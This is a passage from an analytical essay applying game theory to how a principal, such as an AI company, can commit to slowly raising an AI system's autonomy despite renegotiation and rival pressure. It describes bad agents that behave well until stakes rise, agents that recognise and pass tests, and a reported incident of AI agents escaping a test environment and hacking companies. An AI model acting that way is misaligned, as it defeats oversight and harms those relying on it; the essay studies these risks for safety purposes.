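Economists encountered an earlier form of this problem in communities where someone who cheats can always find a new partner and each new pair would like to skip its slow start. In *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, Kranton (1996) describes a "bond" that partners provide by accepting less at the beginning, and finds that they are no longer tempted to skip it if each is uncertain enough about how much the other values the future.

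In the simplest model that Ghosh and Ray examine, some people are patient and the rest always cheat. New partners who set the stakes by bargaining will start low only if they doubt each other enough, which requires the share of patient people to be below a threshold. Above it, they are confident enough in each other to start high, so a cheater loses little by starting again with someone else. In an example where cheating a cooperative partner yields twice as much as cooperating with one, patient people must make up less than half of the population.

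The trust game has no such threshold, because an agent who betrays gets nothing afterwards, however cautious other principals are. As the share of good agents approaches 1, so does the starting stake. A principal whose agents can move to another principal with a clean record is closer to the community model. Her caution may then do little to deter betrayal if all the other principals trust newcomers immediately.

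Ghosh and Ray conjecture that in populations with many degrees of patience, stakes must rise strictly until they level off for good. A temporary plateau wouldn't last, since the partners would raise the stakes sooner than planned. If they are right, a probation at one fixed stake is a poor choice for anyone who can't commit to keeping the stake fixed until the probation ends.

### Testing the assumptions

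Hua and Watson let the principal alone decide on changes. If the agent also had to agree, the test would be easier to pass, because agents would refuse to stall. If the agent could dictate changes, the stakes would start higher and rise at a pace that kept the principal's expected value at zero until all bad agents had gone. An employee or supplier with enough bargaining power could therefore take all of the principal's expected gain while the stakes rise, without betraying her.

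The test also compares a plan only with later or slightly earlier parts of itself, so it does not rule out that a principal might prefer a completely different plan. This matters less when periods are very short, because any other trusting plan that passed the test would be almost the same. The schedule also does not need the threat that all trust collapses if the principal departs from it. In one version that Hua and Watson construct, play returns to the original path within two periods of a departure.

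A more practical weakness is that she loses little by departing slightly from the schedule. In the repaired thirty-period example, she would lose about 0.004 out of 2.20 by jumping a single period ahead in period 2, and nothing by stalling for one period. She would lose about 3.0 by jumping to full stakes. A slight reason to hurry that the model leaves out, such as a bonus for finishing early, could be enough to move her one period ahead. If agents know about that reason, the schedule has to account for it from the start.

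The length of the schedule depends heavily on the gap between good agents and the least tempted bad ones. In the example with a third of agents good, that gap runs only from 10 to 10.0105, and the schedule takes about 83 units of time. With the same starting stake, it would take about 37 if the least tempted bad agent had x = 11, and about 109 if that agent had x = 10.001. Without any gap the schedule never ends, and Hua and Watson find that the stake could then level off anywhere above 0. They suggest letting the principal jump to full stakes once only a small fraction of bad agents remains, which would rule out levelling off below 1. This seems sensible when the gap is tiny too, because the last part of the schedule takes so long and removes so few bad agents. But a principal who plans to do this should say so in the original plan, since the least tempted bad agents will wait for the jump.

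The schedule also depends on the principal seeing every betrayal. She can raise the stake only because bad agents are leaving, and an agent whose betrayal goes unseen doesn't leave. Suppose that in the example with a third of agents good, each bad agent betrays at the expected time, half of these betrayals go unseen, and the agents who get away with it behave well until the stake reaches 1. By then the principal would calculate from the formula that every remaining agent is good, but about half of them are bad. Because imperfect monitoring also changes the agents' incentives, she can't correct the schedule just by starting at a lower stake. She has to recalculate both the growth limit and her estimate of p.

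## Choosing something that binds the principal

A written contract would not hold the principal to a slow schedule. Even if she and the agent signed the thirty-period plan, a court would enforce it only if one of them complained. Neither would complain about a jump, because, as Hua and Watson note, every type of agent welcomes any jump that the principal wants. In the running example, going to full stakes in period 2 gains the principal and a good agent 6.3 each, because cooperation gives both the same payoff.

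*Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) distinguishes external enforcement, by courts and other third parties, from self-enforcement, where the parties keep an agreement because it suits each of them. If a plan drives out all the bad agents in period 1, neither kind of enforcement binds the principal to it from period 2 onwards. It wouldn't help if the agent threatened to walk out whenever the principal raised the stakes faster than planned. *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) models parties who can bargain again in every period and who settle on whatever is jointly best from then on. By that logic, if both sides wanted the faster increase, the agent would drop the threat when they next bargained.

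### Plans that both sides can reopen

*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) uses the example of a school test to show why the freedom to reopen a contract can hurt the people who signed it. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier if she cancelled the test. But pupils who expect her to cancel it don't study. The low stakes after period 1 are like the test, because by then they have already served their purpose.

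Dewatripont's *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (1989) studies labour contracts in which only the firm knows how profitable it is. Dewatripont and Maskin give a simplified version with a firm and an insurer. The insurer supports the firm in bad times but can observe only how many people the firm employs. To stop a profitable firm from claiming support, the contract requires any firm that claims it to employ inefficiently few people for two periods. A firm that accepts this in the first period has shown that times really are bad, so both sides then want to cancel the second period of underemployment. But cancelling it reduces what a profitable firm would lose by claiming support, so profitable firms start claiming it too.

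If the second period matters enough, the best renegotiation-proof contract lets profitable firms claim to be unprofitable some of the time. Such a claim is then weaker evidence, so the insurer has less reason to relax the terms, but it also learns more slowly which firms are profitable. Laffont and Tirole (1988) found an even stronger effect when the principal can't commit beyond the current period: no first-period incentive scheme gets every type of agent to reveal its ability.

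Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, consider hidden effort instead of a hidden type. A principal pays a worker more if a project succeeds, which encourages effort but exposes him to risk. Once he has done the work, and before anyone knows the result, both would gain by replacing the risky pay with a fixed sum. A worker who expects this has no reason to work hard. The original contract can last only if he shirks often enough to make the principal doubt that he worked, and so hesitate to offer him full insurance. The repaired thirty-period schedule works in much the same way, because the bad agents who remain give the principal a reason not to jump.

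A signed agreement may add little if both sides can change it. In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Hart and Tirole (1988) study a seller and a buyer when only the buyer knows what the good is worth to him. They find that if the two can renegotiate, the best long-term contract comes close to the outcome for Coase's monopolist, who cannot commit at all.

*Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture* (Strulovici, 2016) models a principal who can reopen a contract even more easily. In each round she may propose new terms, and the agent accepts them or keeps the old ones. With some probability the talks then end and the current contract takes effect. If that probability is 1, she can make only one offer and has full commitment. As it approaches 0, every equilibrium converges on the same efficient outcome, and any inefficiency she would have used to separate the two types of agent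 disappears. Nearly efficient terms appear in the first offers, so an observer would see few amendments, but a lack of amendments does not show that the contract binds her.

These results explain the temptation to jump better than they predict what happens next. In Strulovici's model, the principal's costs depend only on the contract, not on the type of agent who signs it, whereas a principal in the trust game loses 12 if she gives full stakes to a bad agent. That risk allows some slow schedules to survive constant revision. Strulovici also notes that any fixed limit on the number of offers would restore full commitment, because the principal could let all but the last one pass. A limit would not do this in the trust game, because the stakes count in every period. A principal who could amend her schedule only once would use the amendment to jump in period 2.

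All of this assumes that the agent's type stays the same. In *Optimality and Renegotiation in Dynamic Contracting*, Battaglini finds that when types can change, even if only rarely, the contract the principal would choose with full commitment may survive renegotiation. The same idea makes sense in the trust game, because a clean record is a weaker reason to jump to high stakes if the agent may have changed since earning it.

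### A penalty for jumping

To deter the principal from jumping in period 2, a penalty has to exceed 6.3 times what one period at full stakes brings her, which is nearly two thirds of what full trust is worth to her. The penalty can shrink as the schedule advances, because she has less to gain from jumping.

These figures assume that she is certain to pay. If there is only an even chance that anyone will collect, the penalty must exceed 12.6, which is more than the relationship could ever be worth to her. The penalty must also cover small breaches. Skipping one period in period 2 gains her only 0.18, but if she skips one at every step, she reaches full stakes in about half the time, and bad agents will wait if they expect her to do this.

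Paying the penalty in advance as a deposit ensures that it can be collected, but the deposit can cost the principal more than the plan is worth. If it earns no interest, even a deposit that shrinks as her temptation does costs her about 2.0 on average, while the plan is worth only 0.58. The deposit must therefore earn a normal return, or the penalty must be a debt that falls due only if she jumps.

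A penalty for jumping ahead of the schedule won't bind the principal if it goes to the agent, who wants the jump too and will waive the payment. If it goes to an outsider, the principal and the agent have a joint gain of 12.6 from jumping, while the outsider gets nothing as long as they keep to the schedule. They can offer him 1 to release them, which makes all three better off whether the penalty is 7 or 100. Watson leaves such payments out of his models for the same reason, and Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that the penalty works only if the outsider is incorruptible. Even then, it has to exceed 12.6 if the agent can help the principal pay it.

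A computer program could collect the penalty automatically. But in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2021) point out that issuers of such programs often keep a way to switch them off, partly because they fear bugs and unlawful transactions. They cite a count that found "admin keys", which let the issuer intervene, in 12 of the 15 most popular financial protocols of this kind. If the principal holds such a key, she can use it to avoid the penalty.

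Signs that a penalty won't bind the principal appear before she raises the stakes ahead of schedule. She may insure herself against the penalty, or choose a recipient who depends on her for other business. Waivers of the penalty are most suspicious in the first few periods, because she gains most from them then.

### A third party who controls the stake

The principal could instead let an outsider decide when the stake rises. The outsider could be offered the same bribe, so his reputation must be worth more to him than the 12.6 that the other two can share. That is plausible for a firm that does the same job for hundreds of clients and would lose them if they learned it had taken a bribe, but much less plausible for a consultant with one big client. Dewatripont and Maskin expect a market to develop for third parties known for their integrity.

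*Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction* (Baghirov, 2021) offers some evidence that stakes set from outside can help. In online experiments, principals decided whether to hire agents who might not share their interests. The stakes either stayed the same in every period or started small and grew at one of several speeds. Principals earned more when the stakes started small. But the treatment fixed the stakes in advance, so principals could not raise them early. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for starting small than for any particular way of holding a principal to the schedule.

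A third party can also help by keeping information from the principal. Brzustowski and colleagues study a seller whose contract works like a mediator, receiving the buyer's report of what the good is worth to him without passing it on to her. The seller may cancel the contract at any time, but she then loses the information in it. This keeps her profit above the level Coase predicted, however often she can change her mind.

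In the trust game, the principal wants to jump in period 2 because she knows the bad agents have left. Suppose instead that bad agents reveal themselves only in harmless tests, and that an outsider keeps the results until a set date. Until then, she still thinks half of her agents are bad, so jumping to full stakes is worth −1 to her. This won't work if she notices betrayals herself, as she usually will when they cost her money. It also won't work if the outsider hints at the results. A sudden request for higher stakes just after a round of tests would be a sign that he has.

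### A reputation across many agents

A principal who deals with many agents has more to lose by jumping with one of them, because later agents may expect her to do it again. In the running example, each new agent is worth 0.58 to her while agents believe in the schedule. If they stop believing in it, she can always turn them away and get nothing, so she loses at most 0.58 per agent. With one new agent in every future period, her reputation is therefore worth at most 5.2 today, less than the 6.3 she gains by jumping. With two new agents a period, it could be worth up to 10.4, which may be enough to deter her.

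Her reputation is not enough to hold her to the slow schedule if she can move all her agents to full stakes at once. With two new agents a period, half of them good, she has on average one good agent at each step of the schedule. Moving them all to full stakes gains her about 91, almost nine times what her reputation is worth. Adding more agents doesn't help, because the gain and the value of her reputation grow by the same proportion. Reputation is a better restraint on a bank that decides about each borrower separately than on a principal who can raise the stakes for all her agents with one decision.

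In the theory Hua and Watson describe, reputation is most powerful when one player is far more patient than everyone else and can imitate a more trustworthy type for as long as necessary. Here the bad agents are patient too, or the principal would not need a slow schedule.

Other agents must also be able to tell when she has broken her word. Rogoff argues in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* that this favours simple rules, since the public has to know when to start punishing. He also warns that reputations are fragile, because the same situation can often end with people trusting a promise or never trusting it, and it is hard to get everyone to settle on the better outcome. He suggests tying several promises together, so that breaking one damages them all. A principal could do this by making the schedule part of a wider commitment that her customers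 and staff care about.

The warning sign is a drop in first-period betrayals. The new agents may be better, but the bad ones may also have stopped believing that the principal will keep to the slow schedule, and be waiting for the stakes to rise. If so, taking the clean records as good news and speeding up would be a serious mistake, because it would give the bad agents higher stakes sooner.

### A more cautious decision-maker

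Governments have a similar problem with inflation. They want people to expect low inflation, but once people have agreed wages on that basis, a burst of inflation would raise employment. If people see it coming, they ask for higher wages, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. That dislike should have a limit, because a banker who cared only about inflation would let employment swing too much after large economic shocks.

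Copying this by putting someone who hates losses in charge of the stakes does very little in the running example. After period 1 the record proves that the agent is good, so even a very fearful delegate sees no danger in jumping. He would prefer the slow climb only if he also doubted the record. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that a bad agent has slipped through and would betray as soon as it could. To prefer the slow climb in period 2, he must count a betrayal as a loss of about 151 per unit of stake, more than twelve times the principal's 12. If he also counted the loss as 12, he would need to think that at least 40% of the remaining agents were bad.

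A better choice is someone who gains nothing from higher stakes, such as a manager whose bonus doesn't depend on output. But he also has no reason to raise the stakes at all. *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* suggests a solution. Under some conditions, a central bank with the right inflation target avoids excess inflation without the extra swings in employment that Rogoff's banker would cause. In the trust game, the delegate's target would be the schedule itself, and he would be judged by how far he strays from it in either direction.

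Delegation is useless if the principal can overrule the delegate. Rogoff takes seriously the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil" for the government, which will step in as soon as the two really disagree. He answers that changing a bank's charter takes time because legislatures are slow, but adds that nobody would use their right to delay the change if everyone in the legislature wanted it. This is a serious problem for the trust game, where the principal and every type of agent want the jump. The delay has to come from someone who would lose from the jump, or from a procedure that takes its full time even when nobody objects.

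Some friction between the principal and her delegate is a good sign. Rogoff expects the legislature to complain that its banker keeps interest rates too high but to reappoint him anyway. If a principal never complains about her delegate, he probably isn't restraining her. He probably was restraining her if she replaces him soon after the first clean rounds.

### Limits that take time to undo

The principal can also make herself unable to raise the stakes quickly. Dewatripont and Maskin show that such rigidity can be valuable. If the firm in their example could not adjust its employment between the two periods, reopening the contract would be pointless and the original plan would hold. Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, find that many more contracts between a buyer and a seller survive renegotiation if renegotiating takes time.

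How long does the delay need to be? Suppose a technical limit holds the stake at one low level, and removing it takes a fixed number of periods. The principal starts removing it on the first day, since she expects to want full stakes as soon as she can have them. The agent knows this. Bad agents leave in period 1 only if the stake is high enough to make waiting unattractive:

| Periods needed to remove the limit | Lowest stake at which bad agents leave at once | Value to the principal |
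|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 13 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The best limit takes 13 periods to remove and is worth 0.35 to the principal. She could get 0.76 from the best gradual climb if everyone trusted her to finish it, but the limit doesn't require a promise. If she counts late losses in full, the limit is also much better than the schedule that holds without a commitment, which is worth about 0.01 to her.

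A shortage of money can also bind a principal. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a lender who wants to refuse further credit to bad projects but finds it worthwhile to continue once she has sunk money into one. If she has no funds left, the borrower must turn to a second lender, who knows less about the project and is harder to persuade. Borrowers with bad projects who foresee this don't apply. As a side effect, good projects with slow returns also have trouble finding money.

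Limits fail when they cover only part of the stake, or when they turn out to be easier to remove than everyone thought. A principal who can't give an agent new permissions may let it run unsupervised for longer instead. Rogoff similarly argues that a government barred from using one harmful tax will be more tempted to use another. The best warning that a limit will be easy to remove is the principal's own preparations. If she has already bought the equipment, trained the staff and rehearsed the changeover, a limit that should take a year to undo may last a week.

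### Fixed dates, gates and escape clauses

A device that binds the principal more tightly leaves her less able to act on what she learns. She may discover in period 10 that some betrayals go unseen, or that a betrayal would do ten times the damage she expected. A plan with fixed dates is easy to check, but it would raise the stake anyway. Rogoff doubts that a rule can cover every situation, since some are too unlike anything that has happened before. He adds that a rule with many conditions is hard to monitor, especially if only the party it binds has the relevant information.

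A gate makes the next rise depend on evidence. It is useless if a bad agent can produce the evidence by waiting, which is why a clean record at low stakes makes a poor gate. A test that bad agents often fail is much more useful. Suppose a bad agent passes with probability e, and that an agent who fails is dismissed and gets nothing. With the stake at α now and α′ after a pass, betraying now is at least as good as waiting for the test when

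eα′ ≤ α(x − 1)/(δx).

This is the growth limit with the next stake multiplied by the bad agent's chance of reaching it. At a stake of 0.1975, the principal can promise full stakes in period 2 if bad agents pass the test no more than about 21% of the time. All bad agents then leave in period 1. If good agents always pass and the test is free, the plan is worth 3.4 to her, compared with 0.58 for the slow climb.

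With the gate, the principal also gains much less by breaking her word. By period 2 only good agents remain, so the test catches nobody and she would prefer to skip it. Skipping it saves her only its cost and the good agents it would wrongly reject. If the test fails 5% of good agents, she gains 0.5 by skipping it, compared with the 6.3 she gains by abandoning the slow climb. A modest penalty would be enough to stop her.

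The test's value depends on how likely the bad agent is to pass it. An agent that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over will always pass, which leaves the principal with the ordinary growth limit. She may also be tempted to choose an easy test or interpret a doubtful result generously, so someone else should be able to see the results.

An escape clause lets the principal depart from the schedule in special circumstances. Rogoff warns that governments will abuse vague clauses, and even a clear one can be difficult to apply. His example is suspending a monetary rule in wartime, which requires a definition of war. In the trust game, a clause can do harm even if the principal never abuses it, because a bad agent gains as much from a jump in stakes that a real emergency justifies as from one that merely suits the principal.

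Even if the principal otherwise keeps the stake at 0.1975 forever, bad agents will therefore wait unless the chance of an emergency stays below about 1.4% a period, the same limit as for any other jump. At that rate, about one relationship in three would have an emergency within thirty periods. In practice the chance is likely to be higher than intended, because the principal decides what counts as an emergency when she most wants to jump, and the agent will agree with her.

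The principal could make the clause expensive to use. If using it costs her somewhat more than 6.3, she will jump only when the gain is unusually large. A penalty that an honest outsider collects already works this way, whereas a technical limit does not let her pay to jump. For this to work, bad agents must still believe that large gains are rare.

A clause that only lets her pause is much safer, since bad agents gain nothing from a slower rise in the stake. Letting her cut the stake needs more care, because a good agent with x = 8 will tolerate a pause of any length but does better by betraying her now if it expects a permanent cut of more than about 22% in the next period.

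## Allowing for rivals who move faster

So far, going slowly has cost the principal only the income she gives up while she waits. If a rival is after the same prize, she may also lose it. AI companies often give this risk as their reason for moving faster than they would like.

### The running example with a rival

Suppose the principal follows the thirty-period plan in which half of all agents are good and the bad ones betray in period 1, at a stake of 0.1975. After each period of the climb, there is a 5% chance that a rival overtakes her, after which she earns nothing. She is safe once she reaches full stakes. During the climb, a payoff one period away is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the same payoff now.

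Even with a good agent, the principal completes the schedule only about one time in five. At the outset, a good agent is worth 2.02 to her instead of 3.53, while she still loses 2.37 with a bad one. The plan is therefore worth about −0.17, so she would not begin it.

A different starting stake doesn't help. For each unit of her first stake, she can expect at most about 10.3 from a good agent, and she loses 12 to a bad one. With these numbers, no starting stake makes the plan profitable once the chance of being overtaken exceeds about 3.5% a period. (If the bad agents all waited for full stakes instead, she would still earn about 1.9 on average, but she would learn nothing about her agent.)

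All of this assumes that the rival is no threat to the agent, which may be true of a dishonest employee if the rival would hire him too. But if being overtaken ends the agent's prospects, waiting becomes riskier for a bad agent as well. The growth limit is then (20 − 1)/(0.855 × 20) = 1.111, so the stake can rise by 11.1% a period instead of 5.6% and still drive bad agents out in period 1.

| Starting stake 0.1975 | No rival | Rival threatens only the principal | Rival threatens both |
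|---|---|---|---|
| Growth limit per period | 5.6% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Periods to reach full stakes | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| Chance of getting there with a good agent | 100% | 21% | 44% |
| Value of the plan at the outset | 0.58 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Value of keeping to it after one clean round | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Gain from jumping to full stakes at that point | 6.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

The principal shouldn't rely on the last column. If a rival overtakes her but she leaves the agent running at its current stake, it can still betray her at that stake, and the growth limit drops back to about 5.8%. The limit also depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that she will be overtaken. If she puts the chance at 5% but the agent puts it at 1%, the limit is 6.6%, and raising the stakes by 11.1% a period makes every bad agent wait. A company that loses its lead in AI doesn't usually switch its systems off,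 so the 5.8% limit looks like the better guide.

### When a lead buys caution

The example treats the rival as a fixed risk, but rivals also respond to each other. The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and builds on. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves everyone with 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the others each get 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing.

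Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then roughly what it expects to get. It prefers to stay behind as long as

s ≤ d/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level, up to 1, that meets this condition. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams minded losing half as much, the same lead would allow twice that safety level.

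Knowing more about rivals raises the chance of disaster in this model. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know every capability, the chance of disaster averages 67%, because the average lead is only a third and teams choose safety levels near zero when the race is close. With five fully informed teams, the average is 83%.

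Information can also make a race less intense, since a team that learns it is far ahead can take more care over safety. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that rivals compete less hard when they learn they are far apart, but take less care over safety when they learn they are close. *Safety not guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds a reason to wait, because actors in its model learn more about a risky technology before they use it.

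In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses once, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than a firm's full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

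The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to let capability get ahead of safety. In one of their illustrations, if one unit of time is ten years, a firm discounts the future at 30% a year. Racing raises its profits by about 20% a year, a rival's racing lowers them by about 10%, and safety research moves at half of racing speed. Assuming for simplicity that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the firms can't sustain a safe pace together if that risk is below 5% a year. Between 5% and 10%, they may either race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10%, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

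Here too, a lead makes a firm more cautious, but only when safety research is not far behind capability. The leading firm then pauses and lets its rival catch up, after which both advance at the pace of safety research. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to disaster in the meantime. A leader is therefore more likely to wait early on, before the gap between capability and safety grows large.

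In that illustration, a leader that slows for a while beside a rival that never slows ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. The loss is much larger when a firm stops for good. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can't restart once they have stopped and that may face a "crazy" rival who never stops. By its formulas, with the same rates and a risk of 9% a year, a firm that stops beside such a rival loses about 41% of what it would get by racing on.

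These models give leaders more room for caution than followers, and there is some evidence that real people behave the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that participants responded to their opponent's last move. It concludes that competition affected their choices, as did their general taste for risk. A leader's spare time is therefore of limited use if being behind pushes the follower into unsafe development.

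Whether rivals hold back also depends on who suffers if things go wrong. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe development is slower and costs more, but the risk falls only on the player who takes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster wipes out both firms' profits, so each has a reason to let the other slow down safely. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would find restraint easier.

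### Promising to hold if others hold

A company can make its promise to keep to a slow schedule conditional on its rivals keeping to theirs. Fudenberg and Koh show when two firms can rely on such promises. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, but once either stops, both race forever. If the danger is low enough that racing is the best response to a rival who races, the arrangement works if and only if, at every stage, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together.

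The firms must be able to see each other's progress, including unreleased models. If new models stay hidden for a while, a firm can race in secret and keep the lead it builds, even if its rival starts racing after finding out. With the rates above and a danger of 9% a year, mutual restraint survives a delay of up to about six years. At 6% a year, the longest delay it survives is less than eleven months. Information makes the firms' promises enforceable here because they can respond to what they learn, whereas in the one-shot race they only learn how close they are.

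This version of the model assumes that hidden AI models do no harm until a company releases them. That assumption is hard to accept when the hidden models are AI agents. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. If hidden models are dangerous before release, the firms need to know about them even sooner.

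Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators get access like that of employees, and calls this the key step for verifying promises about pace. Anthropic has committed to it without waiting for others. A conditional promise also needs an agreed measure of who is ahead, a limit, and a response to anyone who breaks it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on AI capability that would rise as safeguards improve. The company backs perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check it, or settle what happens when a company ignores it. Perplexity would also be a poor measure of the stake, because it doesn't reflect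 what a company lets its system do.

A promise that depends on all rivals is fragile even if the measure is good. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two such promises, both to delay models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

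Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. The requirement that all competitors provide the evidence is also hard to meet. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing it, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but a rival or an AI system could not rely on that statement of intent.

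One fast rival can release every other firm from its slow schedule, because each firm that speeds up gives the others a reason to do the same. The slower firms' restraint also protects the world less once a rival has pulled ahead. *Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams can increase the danger, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. The latter cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aimed at general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects were probably never close to the front, so a sensible promise would name the rivals that count or specify how close to the front a rival has to be.

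The race models also leave out the fact that the agent can read the principal's promise. If a rival's breach frees the principal to go straight to full stakes, a bad agent will wait for one. As with an escape clause, a chance of only about 1.4% per period is enough to make it wait. Three rivals, each with an independent 1 in 200 chance of a breach in any period, are enough to exceed that.

The principal can make the promise safer by limiting her response in advance. If a breach lets her double the stake only once, bad agents still leave in period 1 unless the chance of a breach is above about 5.6% per period. But a limited response is also a weaker threat to rivals. Racing forever after a single breach may deter other companies, though it also rewards an AI system that has been waiting for a race.

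### How strong the pressure is

A company with a lead over its rivals could use that time to be cautious before they catch up. According to Axios, American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, since its open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap. Outsiders can't easily tell how long the lead is, because companies don't release all of their models.

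If its rivals keep moving, a company with a lead of, say, three months can pause development for at most three months before they catch up. A thirty-period schedule with monthly steps takes two and a half years. A schedule for autonomy does not require the company to pause all its development, which it could not do for that long without losing its lead.

Companies also face financial pressure to move faster. Axios calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. To recover that investment, companies need customers to hand over much more work, and giving AI systems more autonomy is one way to encourage this. Roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares, so a slowdown would also hurt many people outside the industry.

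### Whether rivals really force the pace

Many people inside the companies say that no company can realistically slow down alone. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition that blamed "intense competitive pressure" for this. Anthropic gives a related reason for no longer promising to act alone, which is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* mentions another justification for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Pressure can therefore distort the evidence for a gate even if the schedule stays the same.

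The argument about pausing alone is sound within limits, but Anthropic also says in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Both companies that complain of pressure have slowed down. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. So a leading company can tolerate a delay of weeks, but it is much less clear whether it could tolerate a delay of years.

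Companies that complain about competitive pressure also create some of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race, and that it could set an example on safety from second place. He agrees with Amodei that the lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If Mowshowitz is right about the racing, a company that slows down also reduces the danger of being overtaken, an effect that the fixed 5% in the running example leaves out.

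Companies may also honestly misjudge one another. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists conditions that make cooperation easier: developers trust each other, gain a lot from joint restraint, lose a lot from joint recklessness, lose little by being the only one to hold back, and gain little by being the only one to rush. The paper recommends correcting the mistaken belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. A company that overestimates its rivals' haste will hurry, and its rivals will take that as proof that they were right to hurry too.

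The running example gives a better reason to be suspicious when a principal blames a rival for speeding up. After one clean round, she gains 7.9 by jumping to full stakes if she has a rival and 6.3 if she doesn't, so about four fifths of the temptation has nothing to do with competition. She would still prefer to blame the rival, since that sounds more responsible than admitting impatience, and outsiders can rarely check how close the rival is.

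Competition justifies jumping ahead only if higher stakes would fend off the rival. The example assumed that they would. If the 5% risk instead continues at full stakes, full trust is worth only 6.9, and the principal gains 4.8 by jumping, less than she would gain with no rival. For example, letting a coding agent publish its changes without review may please customers, but it doesn't obviously stop a competitor from training a better model.

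The case for hurrying is strongest where AI systems do the research that produces their successors, because more autonomy there means faster progress. Anthropic has chosen to slow down at this point. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. In other work, a company that cites rivals as its reason for skipping a step should be able to say which rival it means, how far behind that rival is, and how skipping the step would keep that rival behind.

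## Writing a schedule for an AI system's autonomy

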